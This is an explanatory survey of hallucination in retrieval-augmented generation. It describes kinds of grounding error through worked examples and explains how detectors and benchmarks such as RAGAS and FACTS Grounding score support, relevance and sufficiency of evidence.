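# Hallucination in Retrieval-Augmented Generation: Kinds of Error and How to Detect Them

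## How retrieval-augmented generation works and how detectors are scored

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches passages from a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to answer a question. The collection can hold information that was not in the model's training data, such as a client's files or yesterday's news, and its owner can update it without retraining the model. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, trace the term to a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues and call the method the default way to adapt a model to outside knowledge.

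Engineers adopted retrieval partly to stop models from making things up. It helps, but answers can still contain grounding errors, which are statements that the retrieved passages contradict or do not support. RAG researchers usually mean these errors when they write "hallucination". A detector is any procedure that marks them.

### One query, step by step

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings of a complete pipeline and queries that went wrong in it. One query, about two court judgments, was whether H. Price or G. Torres had the longer sentence.

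Before any query arrives, the system splits every document into chunks. In this pipeline a chunk has 128 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and neighbouring chunks share 25 tokens so that a fact near a boundary is more likely to appear whole in one chunk. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The query also gets a vector, and the system retrieves the eight chunks whose vectors are closest in direction to the query's. A second language model, the reranker, takes the query and those eight chunks as input and ranks the chunks by relevance. The system then pastes the top five and the query into a prompt for the model that writes the answer, here Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. The prompt tells the model to answer from the given context, to cite the document it used, and to reply "I don't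 know!" rather than invent something.

Price was sentenced to eight years and Torres to four. The search found the chunk that gave Price's sentence, but the reranker ranked it too low to be passed to the answering model. The model answered that Torres had the longer sentence, at four years, even though it also said that the context did not mention Price's.

The query is what the user asks, the evidence is the set of passages the model receives with it, and the answer is what the model writes. Papers also call the evidence the "context", the "reference" or the "source". In this case, the evidence is the five chunks, not the whole collection, so it excludes the chunk that the reranker dropped. A detector that compares the answer with the evidence should still flag the claim about Torres, because nothing in the five chunks supports it.

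According to Tang and colleagues, many newer systems supplement vector search, which handles rare names and identifiers poorly, with keyword search, and "agentic" systems let the model decide whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. The evidence is then whatever text the searches give the model. It may be much longer than five chunks, but the comparison between answer and evidence stays the same.

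### Faithful and factually correct

An answer is faithful if the evidence supports it, and factually correct if it is true of the world. These come apart in both directions. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a passage that dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model that answers 1998. The answer is right, and it is unfaithful. The same query fills the other cells:

| | Factually correct | Factually wrong |
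|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Evidence: 1998. Answer: 1998. | Evidence: 2001. Answer: 2001. |
| **Unfaithful** | Evidence: 2001. Answer: 1998. | Evidence: 1998. Answer: 2004. |

A detector of grounding errors checks whether the retrieved passages support an answer. It should therefore pass a wrong date that the model copied from a wrong passage, and flag a correct date that the model supplied from elsewhere.

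Counting true but unsupported statements as errors can seem perverse at first, and the people who label data for detectors have had to defend it. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this in *RAGTruth*, for which annotators marked errors in nearly 18,000 model answers. One example is a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when the supplied data do not mention payment. They counted such statements because models often get these details wrong and because what a model learned in training goes out of date. They also marked statements that may well be true separately, so that anyone with a looser standard can leave them out. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, argue from the use case. If a customer asks whether a subscription includes priority email support, the answer should come from the company's current policy document, not the model's memory of some other plan.

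The strict standard seems right for company policies and medical records, but less obviously right for general questions where a true extra detail does no harm. A detector that applies this standard does not protect against false or outdated documents, so somebody has to keep the collection correct.

### Contradicted and baseless

A claim is a single statement in the answer that a reader can check on its own. Grounding errors are either contradicted claims, which conflict with the evidence, or baseless claims, which the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

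Yu and colleagues illustrate both with a query about the rules of a free trial. The evidence limits eligibility to new users, requires identity verification, sets the trial at 14 days and allows eligible users one extension of seven days. The model's answer contains five claims. The evidence contradicts two of them, that the policy applies to all users and that users need no verification. It supports two others, that the trial lasts 14 days and that verified new users can extend it once by seven days, although a checker has to combine three sentences of the evidence to confirm the extension. The fifth claim, that the trial includes priority email support, is baseless. By the usual convention, a single contradicted or baseless claim makes the whole answer an error.

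Choosing between the two labels takes some judgment. In one task set by Niu and colleagues, models described businesses from structured data with some empty fields, and several models read an empty field as "no". Niu and colleagues decided that an empty field does not conflict with "no", so they labelled these statements baseless. One can further sort errors under both labels by what went wrong, such as a reversed relation, an altered number, a merged claim or an unsupported addition.

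Older papers call a contradicted statement "intrinsic" and a baseless one "extrinsic", and *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) still does. These terms can mislead because other papers define them differently. *The Map of Misbelief* uses "extrinsic" for failures of the model's own trained knowledge. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes how the definitions shifted and classifies RAGTruth as "intrinsic", although most of the errors in RAGTruth are baseless, which is extrinsic in the old sense.

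### Why errors survive retrieval

Often the retrieved evidence lacks the answer. A vector search always returns its closest passages, even if nothing in the collection answers the query, as Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*. In their example, the query is about the birth year of the director of *Parasite*. One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another mentions an award from 2019. Both are relevant, but neither gives his birth year. Chen and colleagues told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" in cases like this, but the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the time.

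Those were small and mid-sized models, none above 32 billion parameters. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models, some of them much larger, on questions about Minecraft features that appeared after the document collection's cut-off. On average, the models admitted that they did not know in 17.1% of cases without retrieval and in 56.4% with five retrieved passages. Even with retrieval, more than four in ten of these questions got a bad response. For example, Qwen3 32B was asked how many armor points copper horse armor gives, and was given pages that listed leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. It answered that the copper one was not a recognized item and would give 0 points, when the correct figure is 4. When models could request up to two further rounds of retrieval, the rate of correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely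 changed (68.5% to 69.3%).

In the pipeline of Leung and colleagues, human annotators traced 377 wrong answers to the earliest faulty step. For 284 of them, that step was chunking, retrieval or reranking, all of which happen before the model writes anything. The count includes incomplete answers and needless refusals, so it is not a count of grounding errors, but it suggests that many wrong answers start with poor evidence.

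The model may also misread evidence that is perfectly good. Niu and colleagues show a passage which recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model's answer promised the best pictures between 20 and 32 weeks. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that models gave wrong answers to a non-trivial share of queries even with sufficient evidence, meaning evidence that contains enough to answer. Both of these studies used models that are now old. The newer results do not suggest that the problem has gone away: in the Minecraft test the search delivered the passage with the answer for 91.0% of the answerable questions, against an average accuracy of 68.5%. (Part of that gap comes from models that declined to answer.)

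Finally, the model may answer from what it learned in training. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes how findings on this changed. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models still tended to answer from memory. In 2024 Xie and colleagues attributed this result to the crudeness of the swaps, since they found that models readily accepted a false passage if it was coherent and convincing.

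Systems seem to differ greatly in how they respond when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) put 18 questions, three times each, to three commercial products whose document collection lacked the answers. (They work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three.) Google's product answered in 53 of the 54 trials and was right in 33; those 33 answers belong in the correct-but-unfaithful cell of the table. OpenAI's product, under the same instruction to decline when the documents had no answer, answered in 12. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports on a model that, under such an instruction, abstained in all 147 runs when given three true but off-topic passages, although it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without any passages. With real search results, the model was about six points less accurate than with no passages,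 mostly because it declined whenever the search missed. The six-point figure is rough because the two conditions used different instructions.

A correct answer therefore does little to show that the model used the retrieved passages. Tang and colleagues say that crediting retrieval requires showing both that the model could not answer without the evidence and that the evidence changed its answer.

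### Precision, recall, F1 and the false-positive rate

To score a detector, researchers compare its flags with trusted labels, usually from human annotators. Suppose annotators have read 100 answers and found errors in 20. A detector flags 25 of the 100, and 15 of those contain errors. It has raised 10 false alarms, missed 5 bad answers and correctly passed 70 good ones.

| Measure | Meaning | Value |
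|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged answers that contain an error | 15 / 25 = 60% |
| Recall | Share of answers with errors that the detector flags | 15 / 20 = 75% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.67 |
| False-positive rate | Share of error-free answers that the detector flags | 10 / 80 = 12.5% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When the two are far apart, F1 is closer to the lower one. A useless detector that flags all 100 answers has a recall of 100%, a precision of 20% and an F1 of 0.33.

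Precision, and so F1, depends on how common errors are. If the same detector, with the same recall and false-positive rate, checks 1,000 answers of which only 40 contain errors, it catches 30 of the 40 and also flags 120 of the 960 good answers. Its precision drops from 60% to 20%. Precision measured on a test set with many errors is therefore a poor guide to precision in a product where errors are rare.

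### Scoring whole answers and scoring spans

Some detectors give one verdict on the whole answer. Others mark spans, the stretches of text that they take to be wrong. The usual way to score spans, which Yu and colleagues take over from RAGTruth, applies the same formulas to characters. Let G be the set of characters that annotators marked in an answer and P the set that the detector marked. Then, summing over all answers:

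- true positives = the number of characters in both G and P
- false positives = the number in P but not in G
- false negatives = the number in G but not in P

Precision is again true positives divided by everything the detector marked, and recall is true positives divided by everything the annotators marked.

Suppose an answer contains a 40-character error, and the detector marks the whole 100-character sentence containing it. The detector has correctly flagged the answer, but when scored on the characters it marked, it has a precision of 40%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.57.

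Counting characters also gives long errors more weight. Suppose an answer contains ten altered drug doses, each a two-character number, and one baseless sentence of 180 characters. A detector that finds only the sentence has a character recall of 90%. That score is badly misleading, because the detector caught one error out of eleven and missed every wrong dose.

Answer-level and span-level F1 scores are not directly comparable, even for one detector on one dataset. Yu and colleagues scored their detector, RT4CHART, both ways on 2,675 answers. Its F1 was 0.845 by answer but 0.475 by span, because it tends to mark whole sentences. A fixed adjustment can't convert one score to the other, since the two can rank detectors differently. On a smaller set of 408 answers, GPT-4o mini with a single prompt scored 0.727 by answer and 0.081 by span, while LettuceDetect, a small model trained to mark erroneous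 words, scored 0.371 by answer and 0.235 by span.

Human annotators also find spans harder to label. In RAGTruth, two people labelling the same response agreed 91.8% of the time at the response level and 78.8% at the span level, so the labels used to compute span scores are less certain.

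## The kinds of grounding error

The labels "contradicted" and "baseless" describe how a claim relates to the evidence. They don't specify the form of the error, such as two swapped names, a changed price or a made-up detail. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how datasets define hallucination, distinguishes taxonomies that classify errors by their relation to the evidence from those that classify them by form. These two properties are fairly independent. An altered number, for example, can be contradicted or baseless.

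### The parts of a claim

Most simple claims have a subject, a relation and an object, plus qualifiers that give details such as time, place, quantity, condition or certainty. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) used a similar structure to sort errors in machine-written summaries. They took it from frame semantics, a linguistic theory that describes an event through its predicate (the relation) and its participants. For example, a purchase needs a buyer and something to buy, while its date is a qualifier.

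The examples below use this invented passage as evidence: "Harlow bought Brightwell in March 2021 for £40 million. Brightwell had 120 employees. In 2022 Harlow opened a plant in Leeds."

| Subject | Relation | Object | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow | bought | Brightwell | March 2021; £40 million |
| Brightwell | had | employees | 120 |
| Harlow | opened | a plant | 2022; in Leeds |

Each kind of error is a change to this structure:

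- Reversed relation: the subject and object trade places.
- Altered number: a quantity, date or unit changes, or a correct number moves to the wrong thing.
- Merged claim: parts of two or more claims in the evidence form a new claim that the evidence does not support.
- Unsupported addition: the answer contains a detail that appears nowhere in the evidence and does not follow from it.
- Lost condition: the claim drops an "if", "only" or "unless" that limited it.
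- Inference stated as fact: the claim becomes more certain than the evidence allows.
- Wrong attribution: a statement, opinion or finding moves to someone who did not make it.
- Wrong time order: the events are right, but the answer puts them in the wrong sequence.

### Four faulty answers

Suppose a user asks what happened between Harlow and Brightwell, and four models each make one mistake.

| Kind | Answer | Label | Words that differ from the evidence | Sentences to read |
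|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed relation | Brightwell bought Harlow in March 2021 for £40 million. | Contradicted | None; two names trade places | 1 |
| Altered number | Harlow bought Brightwell in March 2021 for £14 million. | Contradicted | 1 | 1 |
| Merged claim | Harlow bought Brightwell's Leeds plant. | Baseless | None, apart from the possessive "'s" | 2 to see what the model joined, 3 to rule out support |
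| Unsupported addition | Harlow bought Brightwell in March 2021 for £40 million to gain its patents. | Baseless | 4 added | 3 |

The number of changed words is a poor measure of how serious an error is. For example, the reversed answer uses exactly the same words as the evidence but describes the whole transaction backwards.

The last column depends mostly on the label. A checker can stop reading once it finds a sentence that contradicts the claim, but it has to read everything to establish that a claim is baseless, because the support could be anywhere. Reading everything is easy with three sentences and much harder with several long documents.

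Whether the evidence contradicts a reversed relation depends on the relation. "Harlow merged with Brightwell" means the same with the names swapped, so the swap is not an error. Two companies can sue each other, so if the evidence is only that Harlow sued Brightwell, the claim that Brightwell sued Harlow is baseless but not contradicted. But a purchase at a given date and price has one buyer, so the reversed answer in the table conflicts with the passage.

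In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) found a role error of this sort in a real summary. A news article said that José Aldo would make the eighth defence of his featherweight title against Conor McGregor. The model's summary called the fight McGregor's eighth defence. Both men and the eighth defence are in the article, but the summary gives the challenger the champion's role.

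A model can also copy a number correctly from the source but attach it to the wrong thing. "Brightwell had 40 employees" and "Harlow had 120 employees" both use numbers from the Harlow passage. The passage contradicts the first claim, and the second is baseless because the passage never gives Harlow's headcount. A check that only looks for the number in the evidence would pass both. Yu and colleagues give a real case in which a source reported that an illness had affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, and the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew".

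The merged claim takes the purchase from one sentence and the plant from another. Strictly, it is baseless, since Brightwell might have had its own plant in Leeds. But a reader who takes "Leeds plant" to mean the one in the passage will see a contradiction, because Harlow itself opened that plant the year after the purchase. Annotators could reasonably choose either label.

In an example from Ding and colleagues, a summary merged two claims from an article about golf. The article reported that a day with five holes-in-one had equalled a record, and that Camilo Villegas had made two of them, but the summary said that Villegas had tied the record by making two. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) call this kind of error "false concatenation" in *HalluPeer*, a dataset of errors in reviews of scientific papers. It is one of nine kinds they adapted from *HalluMeasure* (Akbar, Hossain and colleagues,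 2024).

The unsupported addition in the table contains two baseless claims: that Brightwell had patents, and that Harlow bought the company to get them. The rest of the sentence is correct, which may make the motive look as well supported as the price.

### Conditions, certainty, attribution and order

The Harlow passage has no conditions, hedges or speakers, so suppose it has a fourth sentence: "The analyst Mia Dunn expects Harlow to close the Leeds plant if energy prices rise."

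An answer with a lost condition would be "Dunn expects Harlow to close the Leeds plant." Every word comes from the evidence, but the claim is unsupported because the evidence does not include Dunn's view of what happens if prices don't change.

Leaving out a qualifier is often harmless. "Harlow bought Brightwell" omits the date and the price, but the passage still supports it because those details only make the claim more specific. Leaving out a condition, however, broadens the claim to cases the passage may not support. If the evidence rules out those cases, the answer contradicts it. This happened in the free-trial answer described earlier, which extended to all users an offer that was only for new ones.

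"Harlow will close the Leeds plant if energy prices rise" keeps the condition but states an analyst's expectation as fact. *TofuEval* (2024), a dataset of errors in dialogue summaries, has a separate category for opinions stated as facts. The model can also add an inference of its own. "Buying Brightwell allowed Harlow to open its Leeds plant" is a reasonable guess, but the passage reports the two events without connecting them.

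Wrong attribution can present an outsider's opinion as a company announcement. "Harlow expects to close the Leeds plant if energy prices rise" uses only words from the evidence, but it is baseless because the evidence does not show what Harlow expects. The claim could do real damage if employees or investors read it. A system that cites its documents can also attribute a supported claim to the wrong document.

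The source contradicts the statement "Harlow opened a plant in Leeds and then bought Brightwell." To find the error, a checker has to compare the dates in two of the source's sentences. A checker that splits the answer into "Harlow opened a plant in Leeds" and "Harlow bought Brightwell" would find support for both and miss the error. Pagnoni and colleagues give a similar example about the Ebola vaccine. Their source says that scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA before they could run successful trials, and the faulty summary puts the trials first. They had to go beyond frame semantics to describe such errors, because a single frame cannot represent a link between two statements.

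### When a difference is not an error

A claim is supported if the evidence entails it, meaning that a reader who accepts the evidence must also accept the claim. The passage supports "Harlow acquired Brightwell" and also "Brightwell was sold to Harlow", which reverses the order of the names. It supports "Brightwell had more than 100 employees" although the number 100 does not appear in it. It also supports "Harlow opened the plant the year after it bought Brightwell", which follows from two of its sentences together.

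Some inferences nearly follow from the passage but rely on an assumption it does not state. Dividing £40 million by 120 gives a price of about £333,000 per employee, which is correct if Brightwell had 120 employees when Harlow bought it. The passage suggests this but does not quite state it. "Harlow gained 120 employees" needs the further assumption that nobody left.

Paraphrasing can also introduce errors. *TofuEval* gives the example of "make a recommendation" becoming "make a request", which changes what the speaker is reported to have done.

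In *MEMERAG*, Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues (2025) had annotators label answers from retrieval-augmented generation in five languages. Direct paraphrases and logical conclusions both counted as supported, and so did correct refusals. When a model replied in Hindi that the passages mentioned no gas for treating cancer, the annotators labelled the reply a logical conclusion. Because this reply is a claim about the passages themselves, a checker can verify it only by reading all of them.

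Outside knowledge is harder to handle. "Harlow opened a plant in England" follows from the passage only if the reader knows that Leeds is in England. *TofuEval* does not treat everyday common sense as an error, but people disagree about what counts as everyday. In an example from Ding and colleagues, an article said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had collected his sixth green jacket, and a summary said that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans know that the winner gets a green jacket, but other readers would have to look it up.

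Their solution is a separate category. Let D be the document, K be knowledge from outside it and s be a sentence to check, with ⊨ meaning "entails". Leaving aside sentences with no factual content, the main categories are:

- Supported: D ⊨ s.
- Contradicting: D ⊨ not-s.
- Out-dependent: D does not entail s, but D and K together do.
- Fabricated: D entails neither s nor not-s, and D and K together do not entail s.

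"Baseless", as defined earlier, covers both out-dependent and fabricated sentences. Out-dependent sentences made up about 9% of this dataset. The definitions assume that D and K do not conflict, which a retrieval system can't guarantee.

Ding and colleagues also use the label "ambiguous" for sentences whose category depends on how one reads them. In one summary, a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if "in 2007" refers to the protests, but not if it refers to the move.

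### How published taxonomies divide errors

FRANK, the typology by Pagnoni and colleagues, has seven categories of error. Three concern a single statement: a wrong predicate, entity or circumstance. Two concern links between statements: a pronoun that refers to the wrong thing, and a wrong order or causal link. The other two are information that is not in the article and grammar so bad that the sentence has no clear meaning.

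*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has 11 categories because its single taxonomy is meant to cover many tasks, including story writing and mathematics. Only three involve comparing the output with the input: contradiction, baseless information and omission. Four others concern facts about the world, and the remaining four concern failures to follow instructions or problems within the output.

The table shows where each kind of grounding error would go. Pagnoni and colleagues explicitly place swapped roles under entity errors and wrong time order under discourse links. Many of the other placements are best fits to the published definitions.

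| Kind | FRANK | *TofuEval* | HAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed relation | Entity | Misreferencing or contradiction | Contradiction with input |
| Altered number | Circumstance or entity | Contradiction or misreferencing | Contradiction with input or baseless information |
| Merged claim | Entity or circumstance | Misreferencing | Contradiction with input or baseless information |
| Unsupported addition | Out of article | Extrinsic information | Baseless information |
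| Lost condition | Circumstance | Nuanced meaning shift | Omission or baseless information |
| Inference stated as fact | Circumstance or discourse link | Opinion as fact, modality or reasoning | Baseless information |
| Wrong attribution | Entity | Misreferencing | Contradiction with input or baseless information |
| Wrong time order | Discourse link | Contradiction | Contradiction with input |

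FRANK mostly divides errors by the part of the sentence that is wrong, while HAD divides them by their relation to the input. A reversed purchase and a wrong price are therefore different errors in FRANK but the same error in HAD. FRANK's entity category can also include both contradicted and baseless claims, which HAD separates. In HAD, Xu and colleagues count a claim as a contradiction only if the input alone can refute it, and as baseless only if it does not conflict with the input.

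FRANK has no category for numbers. *FRSUM* (2022), which uses a version of FRANK's categories, classifies wrong dates, frequencies and scores as circumstance errors. A count of circumstance errors therefore does not show how many involved numbers.

HAD also includes some errors that are not grounding errors. In one example, the input says Sophie was exhausted after a long day at school, and the output says "Tom found Sophie exhausted." Xu and colleagues' model marks the missing detail about school as an omission. Leaving it out might make a rewrite incomplete, but it does not make the claim about Sophie unfaithful.

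Even taxonomies that share category names can define the categories differently. Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, use FRANK's names in prompts for having a model insert errors into correct sentences. The model is to change the subject and keep the object for an entity error, and to change the relation, the object or both for a predicate error. So if a model wrote that Harlow bought some other company, that would be an entity error in FRANK and a predicate error under these prompts. None of the prompts has the model swap the subject and object, although *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (2024) describes swapped entities as the typical entity error.

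### Overlapping kinds

Many errors fit more than one kind. FRANK's examples of entity errors include the claim that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. The source says that the FDA approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019 and mentions a COVID-19 vaccine two sentences later, so the error is also a merged claim.

Claims about motives are another borderline case. *TofuEval* separates reasoning errors from extrinsic information by whether the source contains the basis for the inference. By that rule, "Harlow bought Brightwell to gain its 120 employees" is a reasoning error because the passage mentions the employees, while "to gain its patents" is extrinsic information because the passage doesn't mention patents. Both are equally wrong to a reader checking whether the passage gives a motive.

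Finer categories create more overlaps. Lin and colleagues had several language models split the paper's nine kinds of error into ever narrower ones, then compared the resulting categories in pairs. Automatic checks reduced 86,800 pairs to 434 that overlapped heavily, and human experts decided which to merge. The finished taxonomy still has 265 entries.

The kinds of error also differ in how easily annotators can mark them. An altered price has an obvious span. In "Brightwell bought Harlow", one annotator might mark both names and another the verb, since correcting either would repair the sentence. A lost condition has no span of its own because the error is an omission. Belikova and Rykov measured how much span boundaries vary in Mu-SHROOM, a test set in which several people marked the same model outputs. In 22.3% of pairs of differing annotations, one person's spans lay inside the other's.

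Annotators agree less about the kind of error than about whether there is one. Pagnoni and colleagues report agreement of 0.58 on whether a sentence contains an error, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For sentences that all three annotators considered wrong, agreement on the category was 0.39. Cruz Blandón and colleagues had five annotators label answers to 150 questions per language. Agreement, by a different measure, was 0.72 to 0.91 on whether an answer was supported, depending on the language, and 0.33 to 0.53 on the detailed labels. Some of that disagreement is harmless, since the detailed labels also separate paraphrases from logical conclusions.

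Asking annotators to categorize errors may improve their yes-or-no judgments. In a check of 201 sentences by Pagnoni and colleagues, the annotators' majority verdict agreed with an expert's at 0.86, compared with at most 0.74 in an earlier study that did not use their error typology. The two studies also differed in their training and annotation tools, so the categories may not account for the whole improvement.

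## What a detector must check between query, evidence and answer

Most of the faulty answers about Harlow were full sentences, which a checker can compare with the evidence directly. Models often reply more briefly. To the question of what Harlow paid for Brightwell, a model may answer "£40 million", which is neither true nor false until a reader joins it to the question. A detector therefore needs the query as well as the evidence and the answer, and it has three relations to consider:

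- Sufficiency (evidence and query): the evidence contains enough to answer the query.
- Support (evidence and answer): the evidence entails every claim in the answer.
- Relevance (answer and query): the answer gives the user what the query asked for.

An answer has a grounding error only if the evidence doesn't support what it says. Insufficient evidence is a retrieval problem, although it often leads to grounding errors, and an irrelevant answer can still be faithful to the evidence. But a detector can't check support alone, because it needs the query to interpret a short answer and the evidence to tell whether the model should have answered at all.

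### Joining the query to the answer

Let q be the query, E the evidence and a the answer. The joint test begins by writing out the full claims that a makes when someone reads it as a reply to q. Then:

- If E is sufficient for q, the answer passes when E entails every full claim and those claims answer q.
- If E is insufficient for q, the answer passes when it declines to answer and E entails anything else it states.

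The table applies this test to the Harlow passage, which covers the £40 million purchase in March 2021, Brightwell's 120 employees and the Leeds plant Harlow opened in 2022. Finch & Co. is an invented firm.

| Query | Answer | Sufficient? | Supported? | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much did Harlow pay for Brightwell? | £40 million. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How much did Harlow pay for Brightwell? | Harlow opened a plant in Leeds in 2022. | Yes | Yes | No |
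| What was Brightwell's revenue in 2020? | £40 million. | No | No, baseless | Yes |
| When did Brightwell buy Harlow? | March 2021. | No, the premise is wrong | No, contradicted | Yes |
| Who advised Harlow on the purchase? | Finch & Co. | No | No, baseless | Yes |
| Who advised Harlow on the purchase? | The passage does not mention an adviser. | No | Yes | Rightly declines |

Only the correct price and the refusal pass. A detector that compared the answer only with the evidence would accept "£40 million" as Brightwell's revenue because the figure appears in the passage. It would also accept the sentence about Leeds, which is faithful to the passage but doesn't answer a question about the price.

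The user who asks when Brightwell bought Harlow has the deal backwards. The answer "March 2021" matches the date in the passage but affirms that Brightwell was the buyer. This is a reversed relation in which the user supplied the names and the model supplied the date. Although the model answered the question it received, it confirmed the user's mistake. A better answer would have been: "It was Harlow that bought Brightwell, in March 2021."

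Finch & Co. may really have advised Harlow, but the claim is baseless because the passage names no adviser.

Detectors use the query at different stages. The RT4CHART detector of Yu and colleagues splits the answer into claims without the query, then gives the judge the query as background for checking each claim. A two-word answer such as "March 2021" would reach the judge as a fragment, and the verdict would depend on whether the judge combined it with the query correctly. A detector could instead use the query when splitting the answer, so that each claim is complete. But the model that expands "March 2021" might then correct the user's mistake without flagging it and write "Harlow bought Brightwell in March 2021", which the passage supports.

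### Scoring support and relevance

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) takes the second approach. It scores faithfulness, answer relevance and context relevance separately, and needs no reference answers.

For faithfulness, a language model receives the question and the answer and turns each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. A second prompt then has the model decide whether the evidence supports each statement. If S is the set of statements and V the set of supported ones, the score is

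F = |V| / |S|

If the score is the fraction of statements that are supported, an answer with nine supported statements and one invented one scores 0.9. That score may be good enough for comparing two versions of a pipeline, but the answer fails under the usual convention that one bad claim makes the whole answer an error. An average of 0.9 across many answers could mean that a tenth of them are entirely invented or that nearly all of them contain one invented statement.

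Answer relevance works backwards. The model reads the answer and generates n questions that it might be answering. The score is the average embedding similarity between these questions and the real one:

AR = (1/n) × Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

The questions generated from the sentence about the Leeds plant would be about when or where Harlow opened a plant, so they should be less similar to a question about the purchase price. By design, the score does not measure whether an answer is true. "Brightwell bought Harlow in March 2021" would score high because it would yield almost exactly the question the confused user asked. The method also seems poorly suited to very short answers, because the prompt contains only the answer, and it is hard to reconstruct a question from "£40 million".

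Es and colleagues tested the scores on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages on recent events. For faithfulness, ChatGPT answered each question once with the page and once without it, and people chose the more faithful answer. The RAGAS score matched their choice 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT rated each answer from 0 to 10. Agreement was 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance. The faithfulness test was easy because an answer written without the page will usually differ from it in many places, so the 95% doesn't show that the score can find one altered number in an otherwise good answer.

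FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, combines support and relevance into one pass-or-fail verdict. Each of its 1,719 requests comes with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to answer only from that document (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). Language models act as judges. Their eligibility check rejects responses that don't properly address the request, and their grounding check rejects any response with even one claim that needs support and lacks it.

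The eligibility check exists because vague answers are easy to support. In one example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user asks for the main reasons that revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this, but the user already knew it. In the first version of the benchmark, the eligibility check lowered scores by 1% to 5% and swapped the top two models in the ranking. When the judges were also shown the document during this check, the average of their F1 scores for eligible and ineligible responses fell for all three, which fits the idea that relevance depends only on the query and the answer.

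The current version is FACTS Grounding v2. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the requests but changed the judges and their prompt. These were some of the scores in December 2025:

| Model | Grounded and eligible responses |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
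| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

As of 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Newer models were not reliably better, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. These scores are not comparable with those from the benchmark's first version, in which the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 83.6% on the same requests. The change of judges and prompt probably explains most of that drop. Small gaps between models also mean little, because the judges often disagree with human raters.

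FACTS Grounding doesn't test whether the evidence is sufficient to answer a request. The request writers made sure each document was sufficient, so a response that declines to answer fails. In a retrieval system, declining is often correct, and a developer who used the FACTS Grounding eligibility check unchanged would penalize the refusal to name Harlow's adviser.

### Judging whether the evidence suffices

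The context relevance score in RAGAS measures how much of the evidence is relevant to the question, not whether the evidence is sufficient to answer it. A language model copies out the sentences that could help answer the question, and the score is their share of all sentences in the evidence. For the question about Harlow's price, one of the three sentences in the passage helps, so the score is 0.33 even though the passage fully answers the question.

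Later tools come closer to checking whether the evidence is sufficient. *ragR* (2026), a package for the R programming language, replaces context relevance with two scores, context precision and context recall, to catch irrelevant and incomplete evidence. But each record it evaluates includes a reference answer, which a live system doesn't have.

Joren and colleagues define evidence as sufficient for a query if there is a plausible answer A′ given the information in the evidence. "Plausible" means that A′ is the right sort of thing, such as a place if the query asks for a birthplace. A′ doesn't have to be true, so a passage with the wrong price for Brightwell is still sufficient for a query about the price. The check doesn't require a reference answer, and a system can run it before the model writes anything.

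Sufficiency is therefore weaker than entailment of a particular answer. Evidence that entails "Harlow paid £40 million" is sufficient for the query about the price, and it remains sufficient even if the model answers "£14 million", which the evidence contradicts.

Joren and colleagues work through some hard cases:

- The query is where Bob was born, and the evidence is that his mother was born in New York. This is insufficient. It becomes sufficient if the evidence adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.
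- The query is which sport Mia plays, and the evidence describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. This is sufficient, because the evidence answers the query whichever Mia the user meant.
- The query is which country Ali lives in, and the evidence is that he lives in Paris. This is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

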